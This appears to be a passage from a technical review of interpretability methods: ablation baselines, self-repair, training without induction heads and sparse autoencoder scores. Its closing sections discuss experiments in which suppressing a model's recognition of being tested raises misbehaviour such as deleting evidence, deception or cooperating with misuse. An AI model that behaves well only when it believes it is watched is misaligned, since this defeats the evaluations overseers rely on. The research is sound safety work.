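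The strength of the evidence also depends on where researchers intervene. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by altering its state at the last word of the first line. That alone is weak evidence of a plan, because a model that selected its rhyme only when producing the rhyming word would also need to use that earlier word. Changing the state at the line break, after the first line's last word, is a better test of whether the model has carried the rhyme forward.

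In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) applied this test to 14 models from three families. Probes could predict the rhyme from the state at the line break in the largest model of each family. But when they replaced that state with one from a prompt with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme at a substantial rate (63% at the best layer). The other models relied on the rhyming word itself throughout. The estimate for Gemma is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts.

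Ma and Rui ran two controls at the last word, replacing the model's state with zeros or with the state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Both produced the new rhyme rarely, if at all. This shows that not just any disturbance produces it, but the controls are easy to beat because neither inserted state contains information about the new rhyme. They also don't show how much the model's normal rhyming depends on the state they replaced.

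These studies show that certain models use information about an upcoming word. None of them trained a model without the ability to plan, so they don't show how well such a model could learn to rhyme.

### Models with parts of attention removed

Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, used restricted models to find out which parts of attention matter. They trained 24-layer models with about 500 million parameters on up to 15 billion tokens. In some models they simplified attention in every layer, and in others only in the odd-numbered layers. They kept the number of parameters the same throughout. The table gives perplexity on text from Wikipedia for four of the six variants:

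| Attention | Every layer | Odd layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.1 | – |
| No access to other tokens | 993.5 | 45.8 |
| One score per token, whichever position reads it | about 90,000 | 39.4 |
| The same random pattern for every text | 84.8 | 39.3 |
| Queries and keys from token embeddings only | 79.9 | 38.7 |

Removing access to other tokens from every layer raises the loss by 3.26 nats, while removing it from half of the layers raises it by only 0.18. If each layer contributed an equal, independent share, the second figure would be about half of the first instead of 6%. The models therefore need some layers that read other tokens, but they don't need every layer to do so. To measure the value of having the mechanism at all, the comparison model has to lack it in every layer, because restricting only some layers measures the value of having more of it.

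The variant with one score per token shows how a restricted baseline can mislead. Its perplexity of about 90,000 is far worse than the 993.5 of the model with no access to other tokens. The variant could have matched that model by learning to ignore its attention layers and predict from the current token, so it must have failed to train properly. Xue and colleagues found extremely large values in its final layers, which disappeared when every other layer had standard attention. The poor result is therefore evidence about training stability, but little evidence about what the simplified attention can compute.

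Xue and colleagues also report average accuracy on seven sets of questions. With the same random pattern for every text in every layer, the model scored 48.0%, which is 92% of the standard model's 51.9%. Random guessing scores 39.9%, or 77% of the standard model's result, so the restricted model keeps only about 68% of the standard model's advantage over chance. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context, the restricted model scored 1.3%, compared with 22.9% for the standard model.

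Xue and colleagues removed the simplified layers from their trained mixed models without retraining. Perplexity rose to between 20,000 and 2 million, and they conclude that the simplified layers contribute to the model. The increase shows that the remaining layers depend on the simplified ones. But the remaining layers had been trained on inputs that included the simplified layers' output, so the size of the increase is a poor measure of the simplified layers' value. A standard 12-layer model trained from scratch would be a better reference for measuring that value.

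### Errors that inflate or shrink the effect

A restricted model makes a mechanism look too important if the model performs worse for reasons other than lacking the mechanism. Its training may be unstable, or the learning rate may have been chosen to suit the standard model. It may also have less capacity, as when a one-layer model has half as many heads as the two-layer model.

The effect also grows if the restriction removes more than the mechanism. The transformer bigram loses induction, grammar and topic together, so the difference of 2.05 nats can't be attributed to any one of them. Even myopic training has stricter and looser versions. Wu and colleagues block the gradient before the model computes keys and values from earlier positions, so the weights that compute them can still learn to find useful information there. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token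 Predictors* describes blocking it afterwards. Those weights then learn only from each position's attention to itself, so the model is less able to learn how to use breadcrumbs, and the gap should widen.

Other errors make the mechanism look less important. The restriction may not block it completely, or the restricted model may start from weights that already contain it. Wu and colleagues' Pythia models had completed ordinary training before the myopic training began, so they may have kept some pre-caching that they could not have learned under the restriction. Short passages also limit the effect, because preparation can help with fewer later tokens in a 64-token passage than in a long document.

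Matching the number of parameters solves only part of the capacity problem. In the variant with no access to other tokens, Xue and colleagues replaced attention with an extra MLP of the same size. This avoids penalising the model for being smaller, but it also gives the model more processing at each position, which may hide some of the loss. The amount of computation still differs, because standard attention compares every token with all earlier ones and the MLP does not. Matching computation instead of size would allow the restricted model to be larger or train for longer, which would probably shrink the gap. The choice between matching size and matching computation also arises for models trained to avoid copying and for models that have to answer without written reasoning.

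One way to detect general damage is to compare the models where the mechanism can't help. In Wu and colleagues' results, the myopic model predicted better than the vanilla one at the start of a text, where there is almost nothing earlier to read. It fell behind only as the amount of earlier text grew, which is what one would expect if the gap came from missing preparation and not from a weaker model.

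## Backup, repair and retraining without the mechanism

A one-layer model never had induction heads to lose. A researcher can also start with a network that has a mechanism, remove it, and see how much of the performance comes back. The result depends on how much of the network can change after the removal:

| What can change | Question |
|---|---|
| The outputs of later components, in the same run | How much does the trained model's output change if this part fails? |
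| The weights, through fine-tuning (a further, usually short, period of training) | How easily can the trained model adapt to losing it? |
| Everything, from the start of training | Can training produce the same ability without it? |

### Compensation within a single run

After an ablation, later components receive a changed input and may respond in ways that offset the damage. Researchers call this self-repair. To measure it, they compare the total change in the output with the component's direct effect, which is the amount its own term in the final sum adds to the logit (raw score) of the right token:

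self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they ablated a middle layer this way, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated.

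Earlier researchers had suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Self-repair can change which components look important. Suppose one head adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit, but later components restore 70% of the loss when that head is ablated. Another head adds 0.5, and nothing compensates when it is ablated. Ablation then gives the first head an effect of 0.3 and the second an effect of 0.5. McGrath and colleagues warn that a small ablation effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant.

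Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text by ablating single heads in several model families. They found it in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. The same head might have almost no repair on one token and more than full repair on another, where the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

### Takeover and released opposition

Two different processes can produce the same amount of self-repair. A later component may take over the work of the ablated one, or it may have been opposing the ablated one and now have nothing to oppose. The table shows contributions to the right token's logit in each case:

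| Case | Ablated component | Later component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, before ablation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Takeover, after ablation | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Opposition, before ablation | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Opposition, after ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases the total falls by 0.3 and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7. But the ablation understates the component's contribution only in the case of takeover, where the component was contributing 1 in the normal run. In the case of opposition, its net contribution in the normal run was 0.3, so the direct effect of 1 overstates it.

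McGrath and colleagues saw two kinds of compensation. After some ablations, a single later attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lowered the score of the model's favoured token, lowered it less. The attention response was larger after ablations in early layers, and by layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from the MLP blocks.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the MLP response to a few neurons. In Llama-7B, the single most helpful neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. These neurons often opposed the head in the normal run and opposed it less after it was ablated. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in directions that largely cancelled out, so the few large changes don't describe the whole response.

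### Repair from normalisation

Some self-repair needs no later component at all. Ablating a head often shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation step divides what remains by a smaller number, S′, instead of the usual S. For a head whose output affects nothing else, Rushing and Nanda derive:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, and the logit falls by 0.21.

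This form of repair depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been helping.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and they treat this as a rough indication. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging, which removes extreme values but also counts every negative value as zero.

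The amount of repair also depends on how performance is measured. In the example, suppose a rival token has a logit of 14 that the head doesn't affect. Removing the head's 0.5 cuts the gap between the two tokens from 1 to 0.50. Rescaling then raises both logits by 2%, so the gap grows only to 0.51. Normalisation therefore repairs 58% of the damage to the right token's logit but only 2% of the damage to the gap.

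### Does the ablation create the repair?

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that the models they studied had a purposeful ability to repair themselves. After finding the effect of normalisation, they warned that many cases of self-repair might be side effects of taking a model off-distribution. They suggested avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, arguing that what looks like repair is mostly opposition that was already there, and that an ablation only reveals it. They asked four language models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of its preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied these neurons gradually and measured how much later parts of the model supported that answer.

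They express each change as a dose. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value on the statement, −1 is its value on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. Standard ablations also correspond to doses. Take the component from the first section that outputs either 2 or 4, and suppose it outputs 4 on true statements and 2 on false ones:

| Replacement | Dose on a true statement | Dose on a false statement |
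|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Mean (3) | 0 | 0 |
| Value from the opposite statement | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −3 | 3 |

Only mean ablation removes the signal here. Zero ablation triples its strength on both true and false statements, and reverses it only on true ones. A later component that always responds to the signal in the same way would therefore seem to compensate by very different amounts depending on the ablation.

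Ahmad and colleagues found that a straight line described most of these responses:

later part's contribution = constant + slope × dose

The contribution of a backup that switches on only when the signal fails would stay flat and then rise. Straight lines fitted to doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, meaning they worked against the original neurons, and the other 16 reinforced them.

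They attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. One likely reason is that they measure the gap between "true" and "false", which rescaling barely changes. Also, replacing a neuron's value with one from another statement does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

The main limits of this study are that Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task and selected later parts that raise or lower the scores of words related to truth and falsity. The share of counterweights may be different for other tasks or parts. The linear relationship also holds only within the neurons' natural range.

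In ordinary runs without ablation, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer in five of seven model families tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*). The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2. When the researchers scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

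How surprising this similarity is also depends on the null model. Patrawala and colleagues count a similarity of −0.1 or lower as a correction. For two random directions in a stream with 4,096 dimensions, −0.1 is about six standard deviations from zero. But real layers' outputs point in some directions more often than others. When the researchers drew each layer's output independently from its actual outputs, a typical correction was only about three standard deviations out. The pattern was absent early in training, which is better evidence that the models learned it.

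This kind of correction can't explain all self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2, yet the best-known backup heads are in GPT-2 small.

Those backups are the strongest case for takeover. On the name-completion task, *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three main name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs after the removal lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their response does support the model's prediction. Removing the main name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

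The backups also respond to this particular loss, rather than to damage in general. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did similar damage. Removing these sets didn't reveal the backups, which the method ranked slightly worse than chance. With normalisation held fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance.

This evidence doesn't refute Ahmad and colleagues, because backups with a fixed connection to the name movers would also respond only to the name movers. The backups' response grew gradually as the researchers removed more name movers, which fits a fixed connection. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same circuit and found that seven followed their straight-line rule, all with negative slopes. However, the backups already contributed 0.57 in the normal run, so as a group they were not opposing the right answer.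 Even if their connection to the name movers is fixed, their response still replaces lost support.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both processes in one model, Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one at a time, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying did so less. By the tenth removal, this suppression had almost disappeared.

The suppressing heads and the backup heads seem to respond to different signals. When the researchers removed only the retrieval heads' direct contribution to the input of later heads, the suppressing heads suppressed less, but the backup heads did not take over. Reduced suppression and takeover by backup heads can therefore happen together, and a total repair score can't separate them.

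Rushing and Nanda think the problem is often manageable when finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when ablation understates their effects. Borderline components are more likely to fall on the wrong side of a threshold. Rushing and Nanda also observe informally that induction heads don't seem to have this kind of backup.

### Fine-tuning after removal

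A network that can't compensate within one run may still adapt if its weights can change. Layer normalisation, which GPT-2 uses, is an example. Suppose the residual stream has size 10 on one token and 40 on another. Normalisation scales both to 1. Deleting the step gives the next layer inputs 10 and 40 times as large as it was trained to handle. Dividing by a fixed 20 instead gives 0.5 and 2, which are closer to 1 but still wrong for both.

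Fine-tuning can correct this mismatch by adjusting the weights that write to the stream and those that read from it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports removing layer normalisation this way from GPT-2 models as large as GPT-2 XL, with only a small loss in performance. The damage from deleting layer normalisation without fine-tuning shows how much the existing weights rely on it, but the small loss after fine-tuning shows that nearby weights can do almost the same job without it.

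The fine-tuned model is useful for studying self-repair because it has no normalisation step to enlarge the rest of the residual stream after an ablation. But it is a different model, and its heads may have taken on new roles during fine-tuning, so ablating them doesn't directly measure the heads of the original model.

The result also has to include the amount of fine-tuning, since enough further training could rebuild almost anything. For a fair comparison, an unmodified copy of the model needs the same extra training. Otherwise, improvement from the additional data could hide some of the performance lost by removing the mechanism.

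Continued training can also bring back the mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried to suppress induction heads in a small model by resetting the weights of any head that began to behave like one. The model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as it would have had without the resets. Good performance after such a removal would be weak evidence about whether the model needs induction, so a researcher has to check that the mechanism is still missing.

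### The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning

Induction heads are the main test case for training without a mechanism. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads drive most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. They found that induction heads appear during a short period of training when this ability improves sharply. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the heads reduced the ability.

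Their measure was the model's loss on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th, so a more negative score means more in-context learning. If those losses are 2.6 and 3.0 nats, the score is −0.4. But many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean working out a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for instance, the model should continue with "Cairo". A long text contains many phrases to copy, and copying them can lower the loss on later tokens, which improves the score without helping the model with a new task.

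Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over prompts with correct examples, and scored the head by how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

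One study compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven of the models, no head was in both groups. But the two scores were related. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the top 5% to 10% of all heads for induction.

Yin and Steinhardt found that mean ablation of induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples more than ablating random heads did. They then excluded from the ablation any induction head that was also among the top function-vector heads. In models with over a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads that were not top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

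On the older measure, however, which is the difference between early and late losses, ablating induction heads had a larger effect than ablating function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. This gap narrowed in larger models. So part of the dispute comes from using one name for two abilities.

Excluding the overlap is a reasonable way to separate the two kinds of head, but it narrows the test to what induction heads contribute beyond any role they share with function-vector heads. A head that does both jobs is left out, and its effect could come from either job. The comparison also favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on answers and selected induction heads by where they attend. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

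Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training, while the reverse never happened. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Ablating heads in a finished model can't test this, because induction would have helped during training.

### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues tested it with a training method called HAPAX, which leaves the text unchanged but ignores the model's loss on any token that completes a repeated pair. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared and "Harry" comes up again, the model's prediction of "Potter" doesn't affect training, though the model can still read the word.

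One study trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which ignored the loss on 31.7% of the tokens. On random sequences that repeat, where copying is the only way to succeed, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower. Twelve of the normal model's 128 heads showed a strong induction pattern (a score above 80%) at some point, compared with one in the HAPAX model.

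A possible objection is that HAPAX weakened copying simply by training on fewer tokens. To check this, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens in each text, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the results were:

| Training | Copying accuracy | Loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens ignored | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

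The number of ignored tokens therefore can't explain the fall in copying. This control ended after a quarter of the full training run, so it doesn't show how a randomly masked model would have done on other tasks by the end.

The main test used 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a capital, forming a plural or translating a word. After full training, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%. Many of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may appear in the examples, where a model can copy it. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%.

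Including the right answer among the examples raises the score of a model that tends to copy, while leaving it out lowers that score, since every answer the model could copy is then wrong. In a test of whether models could judge a text as positive or negative, the normal model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7% when the right answer was missing from the examples. The HAPAX model's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 36.8%, perhaps because HAPAX had discouraged it from repeating earlier words.

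Tasks with many possible answers avoid most of this problem. On four language tasks (antonyms, synonyms, plurals and past tenses), the HAPAX model scored about 40% and the normal model 30%, whether or not the researchers excluded the answer. On translation, they scored 6.1% and 4.3%. These results are better evidence than the overall averages that a model can learn such tasks with much less copying.

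A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored tokens that nearly matched earlier ones, which removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss and cut copying by 89%. However, average accuracy on the new-answer tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the right answer excluded. This may be due to the stronger suppression of copying or to the loss of so much other training, and Şahin and colleagues had no random control for this version.

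The models could still copy to some extent under both versions, so the experiments don't test what happens without any induction. But they show that new-answer tasks don't require many strong induction heads to appear suddenly. Function-vector heads still developed in the HAPAX model, and ablating them still harmed performance on these tasks. In a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model scored 25.2% and the normal one 23.0%.

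Şahin and colleagues had first tried penalising the attention pattern of induction heads directly. This weakened the pattern, but the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. Removing one sign of a mechanism doesn't necessarily remove what the mechanism does, so researchers who retrain a model without a mechanism need to test for the behaviour as well as the heads.

### Adding more copying to the training text

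If induction heads drive in-context learning, extra practice at copying might improve a model's in-context learning. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text alone or with added snippets. Each snippet contained 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the same order, in reverse, or in an order chosen by coin toss. The researchers added fewer snippets as training went on, and used the same total computation for all models of a given size.

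The reversed snippets, used for comparison, had the copying run in the other direction. None of the training mixtures discouraged induction, so the study tests whether more practice at induction helps, not whether a model can do without induction.

At the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers but didn't reliably improve learning from examples. At one billion parameters, all versions did about equally well on standard benchmarks, but the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of short tasks such as choosing an item from a list. It also predicted ordinary text better, with a perplexity of 14.1 compared with 14.9.

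Sabry and Belz then ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer of the trained models. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the short tasks for the largest models:

| Training text | Induction heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| With repeated snippets | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| With reversed snippets | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| With both kinds | −8.7% | −4.0% |

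The model without extra copying practice depended most on its top induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that early copying practice creates several heads that can do the same work, so losing a few matters less. A smaller ablation effect could then mean that a model has more of the mechanism.

The evidence for that explanation is indirect. The ablations didn't exclude heads that also work as function-vector heads, so some of the damage may have come from losing that role. The random controls were also noisy. In the smallest model trained on natural text, removing random heads raised accuracy by 17.0%. The snippets also replaced natural text, so the models trained on them had less training on everything else.

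### Why a large ablation effect can go with a small retraining effect

Induction heads can be very important to one model yet largely unnecessary for learning the same tasks. The natural-text models were never trained with these heads removed, so other components may have come to depend on them. A model that gains little from copying can learn other ways to solve the tasks from the start. The first section's example of two similar input features follows the same pattern.

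The results don't yet clearly show both effects for a single ability. Some of Sabry and Belz's short tasks involve copying from the prompt, whereas the HAPAX model scored closest to the normal one on tasks that need new answers. On tasks that did involve copying, the HAPAX model usually did worse. A direct test would ablate the normal model's induction heads, except those with a second role, and compare both models on the same tasks.

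An ablation can also have a small effect when retraining without the mechanism has a large one. Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small barely affects its answers because backup heads do similar work. A model trained so that no head could copy names might do far worse, because it would lack the backups too.

A small retraining effect, such as a small myopia gap, therefore doesn't refute a claim about what an existing model uses. Nor can we conclude from a large ablation effect that a model retrained without the mechanism would perform badly. Someone who plans to switch off a head in a finished model needs the ablation result, with later components free to respond. If the goal is to choose training data that prevents an ability from developing, the retraining result is the relevant one, because the model may learn the same ability another way.

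## Safety claims that rest on a disputed reference

Developers and researchers also use measured effects as evidence about the safety of AI systems. They may claim, for example, that they can account for most of what a model computes, or that removing a few components removes dangerous knowledge. The strength of these claims depends on the null model, and some hold up better than others when the null model changes.

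### Whether features account for most of a model

A search for dangerous features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can miss whatever those features leave out. An SAE represents each activation with a few features, so its reconstruction is never exact. To measure how much the errors matter, researchers replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual and compute a score called loss recovered.

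This is the recovered fraction from the first section. Its null loss is the loss after replacing the same activations with zeros. As *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) takes a high score to mean that an SAE has captured the features most important to the model's predictions.

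Zeroing does extreme damage here because it often removes the whole residual stream at a layer instead of one component's contribution. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that the resulting loss is so high that even an SAE that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can score well. One of the paper's own SAEs, with 16 million features, scored 98.2% in GPT-4. The paper's preferred measure is the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss. By that measure, GPT-4 with the SAE in place matched a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

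The two figures are compatible. Suppose the full model's loss is 2.0 nats and its loss under zero ablation is 12.0. A score of 98.2% then leaves a shortfall of 0.18 nats, which is tiny compared with the gap of 10 nats but may be as large as the difference between a model and one trained with a tenth of the compute.

Using the mean instead of zero would change this result only slightly. If mean ablation gives a loss of 7.0, the same SAE still recovers 96.4% of the gap, because even a weak language model would close most of it. The choice matters more for bad SAEs. An SAE that outputs the average activation on every input carries no information about the text, yet it would recover 50% of the gap between 12.0 and 2.0. *ProtSAE* (2025), which applies SAEs to a model of proteins, uses both references. It measures loss recovered against zero, but it divides the SAE's squared error by the error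 from always outputting the mean. On the second measure, the constant SAE would do no better than the reference.

Compute equivalents also depend on a reference, which is a series of smaller models and how efficiently they were trained. If each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller improvement as models grow, the same shortfall in loss corresponds to a smaller share of the compute. For example, if each tenfold increase lowered the loss by only 0.09 nats, a shortfall of 0.18 nats would correspond to 1% of the compute. A figure of 10% also doesn't mean that the features explain a tenth of the model, because GPT-4 with an SAE may have the same average loss as a smaller model but fail on different texts.

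*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which presents a design with fewer trained parameters, still use the older score, defined against zero ablation. *SAEBench* treats a good balance between accurate reconstruction and few active features as necessary but not sufficient, because small gains in that balance don't always produce more useful features.

Loss recovered is adequate for comparing SAEs on the same layer and texts, because their ranking is the same for any null loss above the full loss. The SAEs must also use the same number of active features, since using more makes accurate reconstruction easier. But the score itself changes with the null loss, so a score of 98% at one layer doesn't show that the features account for 98% of the model. The results from random networks also leave open whether the features reflect learned computation at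 all.

### Whether a model behaves well because it recognises a test

Developers test models in staged situations before release. A model that behaves well because it recognises these situations as tests may behave worse in real use. Anthropic has studied this by suppressing internal signs of recognition. It reports the results in system cards, the documents that accompany its models and describe their safety tests.

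The researchers record the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as one that says the assistant is being tested and one that says it is having a conversation. They take the difference between the activations as a direction and subtract it from the residual stream while the model responds to a test. This is a form of steering, which means pushing activations along a chosen direction. In some experiments they use the directions of SAE features instead. A strong push in any direction can change behaviour, so they also steer with control directions.

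Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports an experiment with 100 scenarios that offered the model a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence. Without steering, the model mentioned being in a test in over 80% of them and never misbehaved. Later cards report similar experiments using automated audits, in which another model leads the conversation and looks for misbehaviour:

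| Model and test | Control directions | Misbehaviour with test recognition suppressed | Misbehaviour with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, 100 scenarios | Ten random SAE features | Up from 0% to at most 8–9% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5, audits | Random SAE features | Modest rise | Similar but weaker rise |
| Opus 4.6, audits | Unrelated sentence pairs | Moderate rise for one of four directions | Much smaller change |
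| Mythos Preview, audits | Unrelated sentence pairs | Moderate rise for all three directions | Small or non-significant change |

The controls for Sonnet 4.5 are evidence against the idea that steering strongly in any direction causes misbehaviour. But with ten random features, the p-value for a single direction can't be lower than 1/11, or 0.09. The random features matched the other SAE features in length, but not the directions from contrasting prompts, whose lengths varied. Anthropic also adjusted the steering strength to produce the largest visible effect without seriously degrading the output. Most of the directions gave between 1% and 5%, or nothing. The 8–9% figure is therefore the largest effect among several directions at a strength chosen to reveal effects, not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

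The controls changed the conclusion more for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic inferred that part, though probably not all, of the rise in the audits came from steering itself. On tests of flattery and willingness to deceive users, random directions sometimes changed the scores as much as the test-related ones did. Suppressing some of the test-related directions even improved behaviour.

### How controls and strength set the net effect

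Researchers can correct for general disruption by subtracting the effect of a control:

net effect = change with the target direction − change with the control direction

This works only if the control disrupts the model as much as the target does. Suppose suppressing test recognition raises misbehaviour by 2 percentage points per unit of strength. The disruption from steering adds a further amount equal to the square of the strength, but the control causes only half as much disruption:

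| Strength | Effect of lost recognition | Disruption from target | Disruption from control | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 4.5 | 10.5 |

The net effect overstates the effect of lost recognition by 25% at the lower strength and by 75% at the higher one. It would understate that effect if the control disrupted the model more than the target did.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used new controls, which it made by contrasting ordinary sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Like the target directions, these controls come from real differences in meaning, and Anthropic steered with the controls and the target directions at the same strength. It also steered at every layer instead of only the middle one, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.5.

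Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses the same kind of control with three new target directions. The rise in misbehaviour was mainly cooperation with human misuse, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. One of the new directions came from prompts about agents that behave differently when observed, so it may carry information about conduct as well as test recognition. Anthropic ran these experiments on an early version of the model.

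If a direction combines test recognition with caution about harmful requests, suppressing it will weaken both. A comparison with sentences about trains can't rule out this kind of overlap, because those sentences have nothing to do with ethics. Anthropic thought the overlap was unlikely in Sonnet 4.5, because neither the contrasting prompts nor the texts that activated the features seemed to concern good or bad conduct, but it could not rule it out.

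*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) gives a further reason not to rely on a direction's label. It reports that steering towards a direction that detects a concept can suppress that concept. Subtracting a direction that detects tests could therefore strengthen the model's recognition of tests. Anthropic found that the models mentioned tests less often, which is some evidence against this.

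### Separating test recognition from refusal

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tested for overlap in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They looked for neurons whose activity changed when the model wrote that it might be in a test, and replaced these neurons' activations with their averages from other sentences. As a control, they did the same to random neurons in the same layers.

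The first comparison covered only cases where the model didn't mention a test either with or without the intervention, so a loss of such remarks couldn't explain a change in refusals. Replacing 30,000 test-related neurons lowered the share of harmful requests that the model refused from 56.5% to 46.4%. Replacing random neurons lowered it to 54.5%, so the control accounts for about a fifth of the fall.

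The control matters more for another of their measures, a probe's estimate of how strongly the model represented that it was being tested before it had written anything. Replacing the test-related neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, and replacing random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of the drop was not specific to the chosen neurons. The random neurons matched the test-related ones in number and layer, but not in how much replacing them changed each layer's output.

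Next, they kept the part of each layer's output that lay along a refusal direction, which they had obtained by comparing activations on requests the model refused with those on requests it accepted. They then replaced the same neurons as before. The model still rarely mentioned tests, but it refused more often than under the plain replacement. From the difference, they estimated how much each route contributed to the fall in refusals:

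| Route | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| Written remarks about being in a test | 4–10% |
| The neurons' output along the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Unwritten recognition and other internal changes | 39–47% |

The middle row doesn't necessarily show that half of the effect was unrelated to test recognition. If the neurons became active because the model recognised a test, and their output then promoted refusal, recognition caused some of the refusal through them. If they also responded to harmful requests in general, replacing them removed ordinary caution too. The estimate also depends on the choice of refusal direction. With a single direction from layer 44, Feng and colleagues got 35% and 55%.

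### What a model without test recognition represents

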